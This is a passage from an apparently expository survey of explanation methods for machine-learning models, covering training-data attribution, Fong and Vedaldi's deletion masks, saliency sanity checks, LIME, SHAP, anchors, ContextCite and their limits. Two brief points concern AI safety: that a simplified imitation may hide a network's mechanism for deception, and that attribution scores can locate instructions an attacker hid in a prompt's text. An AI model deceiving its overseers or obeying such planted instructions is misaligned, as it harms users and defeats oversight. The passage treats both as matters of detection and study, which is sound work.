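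Even with full access, it is hard to trace a behaviour to training examples when a model learned it over several training stages. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using EK-FAC, probes, activations or a language-model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25%. This generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing random examples did, with refusal as the main exception.

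Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced these behaviours to some degree, again except for refusal. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant-like manner the model had already learned. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through a middle stage of training on 100 billion tokens, which include instructions and worked reasoning. When Rosser and Lee started from a version without this stage, filtering worked somewhat better on the two behaviours they tested, but the effect was still smaller than they expected.

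Earlier training may also help explain why deletion had so little effect in Luo and colleagues' experiments, because the models could have already learned the same grammar then. Dai and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch, removed a similar share of their data, and accuracy fell in every case.

In an informal update, Google DeepMind attributed most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than to other training stages such as reinforcement learning. It cautioned that this might not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

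Where reinforcement learning does matter, the removal test is harder to define because the model generates the answers it trains on. Removing one answer would change the model and therefore the answers it generated later, so there is no fixed set of examples to remove it from.

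## Explanations as rules that predict a model's output

An explanation of an output in terms of the input can be checked without retraining the model, unlike an attribution to training data. Fong and Vedaldi based their 2017 framework on this. They define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs, and they judge the rule by how often its predictions are right. They call the rule a meta-predictor because it predicts the output of another predictor.

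### Turner's true-or-false rules

Fong and Vedaldi credit the idea to a 2015 workshop paper by Ryan Turner. Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, extended that work, using the example of a classifier that looks for credit card fraud. An analyst who receives an alert wants to know the reason for it, such as two purchases in the USA followed by $1,700 of spending in another country. In Turner's system, an explanation E is a statement that is true or false of any input, and it has to be true of the input it explains. Its score is

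S(E) = P(E is true, given an alert) − P(E is true, given no alert)

If a statement is true of 60% of the accounts that trigger alerts and 5% of the others, it scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. A statement that is always true scores 1 − 1 = 0. The classifier's own decision rule would score 1, but it is usually too complicated to be on the list of allowed explanations.

Turner also explained the decisions of a credit-scoring model. For 99% of the test applicants, the best explanation used either credit history or the state of the applicant's checking account. But a model restricted to those two features disagreed with the original on 22.4% of applicants. Simple rules that explain single decisions therefore can't always be combined into a simple model that makes the same decisions.

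### Rules about robins and rotations

Fong and Vedaldi extended this idea to other kinds of rule. Suppose f is a classifier that outputs +1 for images it takes to show a robin and −1 for all others. One rule, Q₁, is that f(x) = +1 exactly when x shows a robin. They measure its faithfulness by its expected prediction error:

L₁ = E[1 − δ(x)]

Here δ(x) is 1 if the rule holds for image x and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over a distribution of images. A lower error means a more faithful explanation.

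For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show robins. If the classifier misses 8 robins and mistakes 12 other images for robins, the rule is wrong 20 times, an error of 2%. If half of the photographs showed robins and the rate of each kind of mistake stayed the same, the error would be about 4.7%. The rule and the classifier are the same in both cases, so an error rate means little without a stated distribution of inputs.

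The error of Q₁ is the classifier's error rate. The rule is easy to understand because people know what a robin is, but it is uninformative to anyone who already knows what the classifier is for.

Another rule, Q₂, is that f gives the same output for an image and a rotated copy of it. This rule compares two outputs without predicting either one. To measure its error, one has to average only over pairs of images that are rotated copies of each other. Two images drawn independently are almost never such a pair, and the rule counts as true for all other pairs, so Q₂ would appear perfect for every classifier if the average included them.

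### Searching for the best rule

Since faithfulness is a number, a learning algorithm can search a large set of candidate rules for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi write this as minimising

λR(Q) + (1/n) Σ loss(Q, xᵢ, f)

The first term is a penalty R(Q), weighted by λ, which favours simple rules that also hold for inputs outside the n sampled ones. The second is the rule's average error on those n inputs. Minimising the sum is regularised empirical risk minimisation, which is also used to fit many ordinary classifiers. Without the penalty, the search could return a table of the model's outputs for the n sampled images, which would have no error on the sample but couldn't predict the output for any other image.

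A rule can be accurate and simple but still useless, such as "rotating an image by zero degrees doesn't change the output." Fong and Vedaldi therefore also want rules to be informative. They consider rules that cover rotations of up to an angle θ. A rule for a large angle implies the rules for all smaller ones, so they set R(Q) = −θ to reward larger angles. The rule has to be approximate because small rotations add up to large ones, so exact invariance to small rotations would imply invariance to all rotations.

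Suppose the error is 1% for rotations of up to 10°, 3% for up to 30° and 20% for up to 90°. With λ = 0.002 per degree, the totals are −0.01, −0.03 and +0.02, so the search returns 30°, which has the lowest total. With λ = 0.003, they are −0.02, −0.06 and −0.07, so it returns 90°. The best explanation thus depends on λ, which the user sets according to how much error they will accept for a more informative rule.

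### Local rules and the gradient

A local rule predicts the model's output only near one input, x₀. If the model is smooth, the first-order expansion gives such a rule:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀)

Fong and Vedaldi use this to interpret gradient saliency maps, which display the gradient ∇f(x₀) as an image. Karen Simonyan and colleagues argued in 2014 that large gradient values mark the pixels that strongly affect the output.

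This interpretation fails for a linear model. Let f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ and x₀ = (0, 3), so the output is −3. The gradient is (2, −1) at every input, which ranks the first feature higher. But the first feature is already zero, so deleting it changes nothing, while deleting the second raises the output to 0.

The expansion predicts a linear model's output exactly for every input, but its slopes don't measure importance. Saliency is about the effect of removing what is in the input, while a slope shows how the output responds to an arbitrary small step.

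Fong and Vedaldi represent removal by multiplying each feature by a mask value m, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 deletes it. They then differentiate the output with respect to the mask instead of the input. When every mask value is 1, this derivative equals the gradient times the input. In the example it is (0, −3), which ranks the features correctly.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
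| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −3 |
| Change in output if the feature is set to 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Change in output if the feature is set to 1 | +2 | +2 |

The last row shows that the ranking depends on how deletion is defined. If both features had a normal value of 1, replacing either one with that value would change the output by the same amount.

For a neural network, the gradient differs between images, which reduces the problem. Fong and Vedaldi think the problem still explains why gradient maps are often diffuse, with strong responses in parts of the image that seem irrelevant.

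### Deletion and preservation masks

A derivative describes only a slight fading of each pixel. To study actual deletion, Fong and Vedaldi search for a mask that gives every pixel u a value m(u) between 0 and 1. They tried three ways of deleting a pixel:

- Constant: the new pixel is m(u) times the original plus 1 − m(u) times an average colour.
- Noise: the same mixture, with random noise in place of the average colour.
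- Blur: a weighted average of the surrounding pixels replaces the original, over a wider area where the mask deletes more.

Let Φ(x₀; m) be the altered image and f_c the network's score for class c, such as the probability of "robin". In the deletion game, the goal is to destroy the score by deleting as little as possible, which means minimising

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The first term is λ times the total amount deleted. With λ = 0.001, deleting another 100 pixels is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.1. In the preservation game, the goal is to keep the score high while retaining as little as possible, which means minimising

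λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The deletion and preservation games can have different answers. If an image contains two robins and either is enough for the classifier, deletion has to remove both, but preservation needs to keep only one. Deletion therefore handles duplicated evidence better than removing one part at a time, which would always leave one robin in the image.

Fong and Vedaldi solve both problems by gradient descent. Their method typically takes 300 steps, with a new gradient at each, whereas a saliency map uses one gradient. They contrast this with LIME's linear surrogates, which need about 5,000 altered images.

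### Masks that exploit the network

The search can find a mask that lowers the probability without deleting the object. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave one photograph a probability of 0.9964 for "espresso". A mask that added fine swirls along the rim of the cup lowered this to 0.0000. In a photograph of a maypole, another mask left the pole in place but added sharp shapes to the sky, and the probability fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000.

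These masks show that certain patterns disrupt the network. But the patterns almost never occur in ordinary photographs, so they don't explain why the network recognised the cup or the pole. Constant colours and noise produce such patterns more easily than blur does, because they can create sharp contrasts.

Fong and Vedaldi use three remedies. They shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so a mask can't depend on exact alignment. They penalise differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth shapes. They also learn a mask of only 28 × 28 values, then enlarge and blur it, so it can't contain fine detail. The full objective for the deletion game is

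λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x₀ shifted by τ; m))]

The second term is the smoothness penalty, where β controls how much weight abrupt changes get. The last term is the average score over the random shifts τ.

### What the 2017 experiments found

With these changes, blurring only part of a photograph of a flute lowered the flute score from 0.9973 to 0.0007. Masks could also settle disagreements between explanations. For a pickup truck, another saliency method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box there raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the learned mask instead lowered the original score to 0.018.

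For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", one mask unexpectedly highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi checked this, blurring the jar lowered the class score from 0.610 to 0.351, but blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They also looked at some of the training images for this class, in which spoons appeared to be more common than jars.

On average, their masks led to smaller boxes than the other methods needed to suppress the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. This test somewhat favours their method, because its search optimises nearly the same quantity. A test on 5,000 images gives stronger evidence. They simplified the masks to on-or-off shapes, and the scores still fell quickly when they applied these shapes with blur, noise or a constant colour, so the effect didn't depend on the details of the original masks.

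They also tested the general hypothesis that animals' faces matter more to the network than their feet. In 3,558 images from 76 animal classes, the masks deleted eyes more than feet on average in every class. The difference was large for tigers and small for bison.

The masks looked abnormal on adversarial images, which contain faint noise added to cause a wrong answer. A classifier given only the masks distinguished adversarial from clean images with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the mask to an adversarial image restored the network's original answer about 41% of the time.

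The method was weaker at the pointing game, which measures how often a map's highest point lies on the named object. It scored 37.5%, compared with 27.9% for always choosing the centre of the image and 51.0% for the best method. But the pointing game is a poor test of faithfulness. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise dumbbells by the arms holding them. A faithful map would highlight the arms and lose points for missing the dumbbell.

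### Extremal perturbations

The 2017 objective adds up the score, the mask's size and its roughness, although these have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and it is unclear how to compare them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes this trade-off by fixing the mask's area in advance, allowing only masks with a guaranteed minimum smoothness, and searching for the one that keeps the score highest.

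They repeat this for several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and report the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen threshold, usually the score for the whole image. They call the result an extremal perturbation. Unlike a 2017 mask, it implies that no smaller region in the allowed family would reach the threshold. This depends on gradient descent finding the best mask at each area, which isn't guaranteed.

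Fixing the areas also let Fong and colleagues measure how the score changed as more of the image was revealed. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, revealing a larger region never lowered the score, up to the smallest area that matched the score for the whole image. For a photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. The new masks also did much better at the pointing game than the earlier ones. On one set of photographs they scored 88.0%, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM, a widely used method, although Grad-CAM did slightly better with a different network.

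These methods explain the score of a single class, but a model that answers questions about images produces a whole sentence. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) extended masks to such models. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked who had painted a picture. It answered Leonardo da Vinci when shown the picture and Vincent van Gogh when the picture was completely blurred. Many of the words in its original answer, such as "painting" and "by", were about equally probable with or without the blurring.

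Xing and colleagues therefore keep only the tokens that depend most on the image. For each token of the original answer, they compute

log P(token | image, question, earlier tokens) − log P(token | blurred image, question, earlier tokens)

They select the tokens for which this difference exceeds a threshold, except the first token of the answer, and add up their log-probabilities to get the score f. A single mask has to keep f high when the model receives only the selected region and low when it receives only the rest.

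Their method beat the alternatives on deletion and insertion tests for three models, though these tests again measure nearly the same thing that the search optimises. They also found that models sometimes answered correctly while relying on an irrelevant part of the image. On a benchmark designed to require vision, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in about a quarter of cases. A map of the image can explain little about those answers because the model hardly used the image.

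### Maps that don't depend on the model

Many saliency methods make no explicit prediction, so people have often judged them by whether the highlighted regions look sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this can be badly misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the real labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, both changes should alter it.

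The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. An edge map outlines the object in a photograph, so a viewer can easily mistake it for an explanation of why the network recognised that object.

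Gradient times input, which works for the linear example, had mixed results. After randomisation, its maps still looked like the original object, but so many values had changed sign that their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The maps still resembled the object because the method multiplies by the input. A black pixel has value zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of a white digit on a black background stays visible.

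Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map might highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They created tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed the sanity check, highlighting the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the other networks.

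This weakens the case against Guided Backprop, but not the warning about judging maps by eye. Passing the test also proves little. The gradient of a linear model passes because it equals the weights and changes whenever they do, but it gives the wrong ranking for the input (0, 3). Fong compares such checks to unit tests in software, which can detect a fault but can't show that a method is good.

### Prediction and mechanism

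A meta-predictor avoids this problem because its predictions would fail on a randomised network. But it can predict well without describing how the network works. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs are identical, so no rule about the outputs can show which method a program uses.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, raises this problem for simplified models that researchers build to imitate a network's internal computations. Such a model may contain features and circuits that don't exist in the original. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the imitation, the original may still have one.

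Explanations that predict a model's output on familiar kinds of input can fail on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared networks with simplified versions of themselves. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but matched them less closely on others, such as code in programming languages the networks hadn't seen in training, where they often underestimated how well the originals would do.

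The same can happen with the robin rule. If the classifier responds to orange breasts, the rules "it responds to robins" and "it responds to orange breasts" might still be equally accurate on ordinary photographs. Photographs of robins from behind would show which rule is right, but only if the tester thinks to include some. A rule's low error on one distribution therefore can't show that it will hold on others.

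Deletion masks are also weak by the framework's own standard. Each mask predicts the network's output for one alteration of one image, and the search for the mask already used that output. The random shifts and the test with simplified masks cover more alterations, but they don't measure a rule's error over a broad, stated distribution of inputs. Unnatural alterations can also affect the result, because a network may respond to the strangeness of a blurred patch as well as to the loss of what was there. Fong describes later work that fills the deleted region with generated content to make the image more realistic.

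Fong and Vedaldi answer the objection about mechanism by distinguishing what a network does (the properties of its input-output function) from how its internal parts produce those properties. They mainly study what it does. On this view, two networks that always give the same outputs should have the same explanation. This answer is reasonable as long as nobody presents the rule as a description of the network's internal reasoning. The approach also suits many practical purposes, such as finding out whether a classifier relies on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce.

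*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar position but also applies it to internal mechanisms. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Interpretability methods can produce the same kind of false result. For example, a simple classifier can use the internal states of a language model with random weights to partly predict whether a film review is positive.

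The proposed remedy is to treat every explanation as a simpler model used to answer stated questions about the network. Researchers would have to specify which questions they ask and how often, what forms an explanation may take, and how they measure its errors. They would also apply the same method to a randomised network and compare the results. The questions can include what the network would output if one of its internal units were set to a particular value, which turns claims about mechanism into testable predictions.

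This gives some evidence of how a network produces its outputs, but doesn't settle the question. Several pathways inside a network may each be enough to produce the same output, so switching one off may leave the output unchanged, and incompatible accounts of the mechanism can fit the same experiments. Intervening on more parts of the network, or on several at once, can rule out some of these accounts.

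## Local surrogate models and the limits of what they predict

A deletion mask shows how a network responds to one alteration of an input. A local surrogate is fitted to the network's outputs on many altered versions of the input, and it also predicts the network's output on versions that haven't been tested.

### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It has five steps:

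1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered versions by removing randomly chosen parts. A removed word disappears, and a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the classifier on each version and record the probability of the class to be explained.
4. Give each version a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user chooses. With σ = 0.5, a version at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02.
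5. Select K parts with the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, then fit the coefficients of those parts by weighted least squares.

The K coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was relying on a quirk of the data set that was not apparent from its accuracy.

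*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) acknowledges two weaknesses of LIME. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain this, because the colour covers the whole image. And if the classifier's response is strongly curved even near the input, no linear surrogate will fit it well. The paper suggests measuring the fit on the altered versions of the input and showing the result to the user. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) points out that LIME implementations don't usually set aside separate versions for testing, so a surrogate can fit its own sample well and still predict new versions badly.

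### How SHAP chooses its weights

LIME's users choose the weighting by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived it instead from three properties that they wanted the scores to have:

- Local accuracy: the baseline plus all the scores equals the model's output for the original input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input has a score of zero.
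- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

The Shapley values from game theory are the only set of additive scores with all three properties. Each value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a loan model's output is 10 with no information, 30 with income alone, 20 with savings alone and 60 with both. Income adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is 30. Savings add 10 if they come first and 30 if they come second, so their score is 20. The baseline of 10 and the two scores add up to 60, the model's output with both features.

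Lundberg and Lee call their method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They also showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same scores. With M features, a version that keeps s of them has the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. With ten features, versions that keep one or nine have a weight of 0.1, while versions that keep five have a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the complete input and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in those two cases. LIME's weights simply fall as a version gets further from the original.

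An exact SHAP calculation needs the model's output for all 2^M subsets of the M features. For 15 features this is 32,768 subsets, but for a document of 98 sentences, with each sentence as a feature, it is about 3 × 10²⁹, so SHAP uses a sample. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other data and averages the outputs, usually treating the features as independent. This can create combinations that never occur, such as a five-year-old with 20 years of employment.

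### Rules with a stated scope

A LIME weight does not show how far from the original input it applies. For example, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in one sentence and a negative weight in another, as the documentation of Alibi, an open-source explanation library, notes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaces the weights with a rule, such as "if the review contains both 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive".

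Each rule, or anchor, has a precision and a coverage. Precision is how often the model keeps its original prediction when an altered input satisfies the rule. Coverage is the share of altered inputs that satisfy the rule. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), a four-word anchor for a positive restaurant review has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. Out of 1,000 altered reviews, about 120 would contain all four words, and the classifier would rate about 116 of those positive.

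The search looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a required precision. Because precision is estimated from a sample, *MAnchors* (2025) requires the true precision to be at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest rule that reached the required precision.

An anchor gives a sufficient condition and makes no prediction when that condition fails, as it does for 88% of the altered inputs in the restaurant review example. A linear surrogate predicts the output for every altered input, but with no guarantee of accuracy for any of them.

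### Infidelity

To compare explanations that consist of scores, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced a measure of how badly the scores predict changes in the output:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of scores, I is the change subtracted from the input x, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of changes. If two features, each with value 1, have scores of 3 and 1, the predicted drop from setting both to zero is 4. If the output falls by 5 instead, the squared error is 1. Unlike a correlation, infidelity penalises predictions of the wrong size.

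The best explanation depends on which input changes are averaged over. Yeh and colleagues showed that several existing methods each minimise infidelity for a different kind of change. Except for the gradient, the results in the table are for scores multiplied by the change in the input.

| Change to the input | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
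| Setting one feature at a time to zero | The effect of removing each feature alone |
| A single jump to a fixed baseline input | Any scores that add up to the total change in output |
| Removing random subsets, with SHAP's weights | Shapley values |

The changes should therefore match what the user wants to know. Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from images instead of scattered pixels. They argue that removing scattered pixels tests little, because the surrounding pixels still contain most of the information.

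Sensitivity is the most an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never changes has a perfect sensitivity of zero but is useless. However, moderately averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can lower both its sensitivity and its infidelity.

### Deleting sentences from a prompt

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, creates shortened versions of the supplied text by randomly deleting sentences, keeping each with probability one half. It computes the log-odds of the original answer given each version, so the model doesn't have to write a new answer. It then uses the lasso to fit a linear surrogate to these log-odds, typically from 32 to 256 shortened versions.

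In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a 98-sentence text. Ordinary least squares would need at least 99 different deletions to determine 98 scores and a baseline. The lasso needed only 32 because few sentences mattered. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. The surrogate's predictions were close to the model's outputs on new deletions.

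Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers to questions, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell after deleting the highest-scoring sentences, and used the LDS to measure how well the scores ranked random deletions by their effect. When fitted to only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

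The scores could also be used to find instructions that an attacker had hidden in the text. The sentence containing the instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time. Llama-3-8B also got better at detecting its own wrong answers when it checked them against only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole text.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite doesn't give more weight to prompts close to the original. Random deletion from a 98-sentence text removes about 49 sentences, and rarely fewer than 39. The surrogate is therefore fitted and tested mostly on prompts with about half the text missing, although users will often want to know the effect of removing one sentence.

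### Two sentences that each suffice

Suppose two sentences in a text each give the date of a meeting, and the model gives the right date if the input includes at least one of them. Let the output be 1 if the date is right and 0 otherwise. Removing only one of the sentences doesn't change the output.

A least-squares fit over all four possible deletions gives each sentence a weight of 0.5 and sets the baseline at 0.25. A datamodel likewise gives each of two identical training documents a weight of 0.5. The table compares the fit's predictions with those of other methods.

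| Sentences kept | True output | Least squares | SHAP | One removal at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

Least squares is wrong by 0.25 in every case, and it predicts 1.25 for the full text, which is not a possible probability. SHAP also gives each sentence 0.5, but it has to match the model's output exactly when both sentences are present and when neither is, so its errors fall on the two cases with one sentence. Removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. These scores correctly predict the effect of deleting either sentence alone, but they suggest that the model never used the text.

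The scores also depend on how the fit weights the versions with deleted sentences. If each deletion halves a version's weight, as a LIME-style kernel might, the fit gives each sentence a score of 0.33. If each deletion divides the weight by ten, each score drops to 0.09, even though the sentences and the model are the same.

Using log-odds, as ContextCite does, removes the impossible probability. Suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 1% with neither of the two sentences and 99% with one or both. The log-odds are then −4.6 and 4.6, and the fit predicts probabilities of 9% with neither sentence, 91% with either one alone, and 99.9% with both. These predictions are fairly accurate, but each sentence gets a score of 4.6, which wrongly implies that removing it from the full text would lower the log-odds by 4.6.

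A method could also have a good LDS without detecting that the sentences are interchangeable, since the rank correlation between the least-squares predictions and the true outputs is 0.82. With anchors, the rules "the first sentence is present" and "the second sentence is present" each have a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half, but a reader shown only one rule can't tell that the other works equally well.

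### Interactions and other successors

A surrogate can represent two interchangeable sentences if it has a term for the pair. Let a and b be 1 when the first and second sentences, respectively, are present and 0 when they are absent. Then a + b − ab correctly gives 0 when both sentences are absent and 1 when at least one is present. The number of terms makes this approach difficult, since a text of 128 sentences has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three.

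*SPEX* (2025) makes this practical by assuming that only a few interactions matter and using a sparse Fourier transform to find them. On inputs too long for earlier interaction methods, its surrogates were much more faithful than those with one score per feature. In one text of 128 sentences, the group of three it ranked as most important matched the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), which aims to find such interactions with fewer runs of the model, SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, while an earlier framework was limited to about 20.

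Other successors keep one score per part. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's procedure to single tokens, and *SelfCite* (2025), which trains language models to cite their sources, uses ContextCite's scores to obtain citations. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the outputs of AI agents through conversations with many turns. It fits the same kind of surrogate to 64 random deletions. It also applies the scoring recursively, which improved its results for all four models tested.

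*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model runs a method needs in total to approximate the effect of removing each part of a text by itself, assuming that the model's response is stable. This could make such scores much faster to compute for long texts. But if either of two sentences is enough to produce the output, even perfect estimates would give both a score of zero, because removing only one changes nothing.

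### Inputs unlike the training data

A prompt with half its sentences missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example of why this matters. Someone trains a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains its outputs by replacing each word with a special mask token. The classifier never saw that token in training, so its output for the token depends mostly on its initial parameters and other training settings. Every explanation therefore compares the output for a real word with a largely arbitrary one.

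The surrogate may still predict the classifier's response to masked words perfectly. Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but this explanation partly reflects the model's random initialization.

One experiment tested which way of removing words disturbs models least by removing random words from the inputs of two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and measuring the drop in accuracy. Each method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy came from the method. Replacing the words with mask tokens or blocking the model's attention to them lowered accuracy least. Cutting the words out, as ContextCite does with sentences, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did, and replacing them with zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did.

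*Tokengeist* blocks attention for a different reason, to keep the answer's tokens at the same positions. Large language models train on many kinds of fragmentary text, so a missing sentence probably disturbs them less than a missing word disturbs BERT. Hase and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this.

One proposed remedy for models' odd responses to unfamiliar inputs was to train them on both complete inputs and copies with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy on normal inputs by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points. On one data set, a random search could find a few words that kept an ordinary model's confidence as high as the full input did. For the specially trained models, confidence fell by 15 points even with the best words the search could find. Some of the explanations' apparent success on ordinary models had therefore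 come from those odd responses. This training can't help explain an existing model, because it produces a different one.

The study also used LIME and random search, with the same number of runs each, to find a small set of words that preserves the prediction. Random search did better in nine of ten comparisons, but LIME did better in most comparisons when the goal was to find words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. The words with the highest scores in a surrogate are therefore not necessarily the best small set.

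### Explanations for different neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient, all fit a linear model to the original model. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use, meaning the distribution of altered inputs, and in how they measure error.

Under the "no free lunch" theorem for explanations, no explanation is accurate on every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let d be the smallest value that a linear surrogate's largest error over all inputs can take. However well a linear surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least d.

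For example, let f(x) = |x| for x between −2 and 2. Near x = 1, the line g(x) = x matches f exactly. At x = −2 it predicts −2, but the true output is 2, an error of 4. The line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is the constant 1, which is never off by more than 1 but describes f poorly near x = 1. For a linear model, d is zero and one surrogate can be right everywhere.

Han and colleagues confirmed this on a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy from 20 features. They removed or altered the features that each method rated least important, and counted a method as better if the output changed less. LIME, SHAP and similar methods did best when they set the features to zero, while the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it did best when they added a little noise instead. The choice of test can therefore determine which method does best. *Navigating Disagreement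 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats infidelity as one of several such criteria that can conflict.

Even so, scores from one neighbourhood may contain useful information about another. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a perturbation method to find the part of a passage that most affected a model's answer to one question. They then had a language model predict the first model's answer to another question about the passage. Naming the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points for the three models tested. Naming the most important token changed that share by at most about one point. A sentence may help more because it gives context that a single token lacks.

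### When scores are no better than guessing

Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many models, SHAP scores can't answer this kind of question better than guessing. The result covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
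- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The proof needs two conditions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and some baseline inputs must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to include models that combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

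A case with one feature shows why the scores fail. Suppose the feature x is 1 and its baseline is 0. Model A outputs x. Model B rises with a slope of 3 until x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Anyone who predicts the effect of this increase from the score alone has to give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about at least one.

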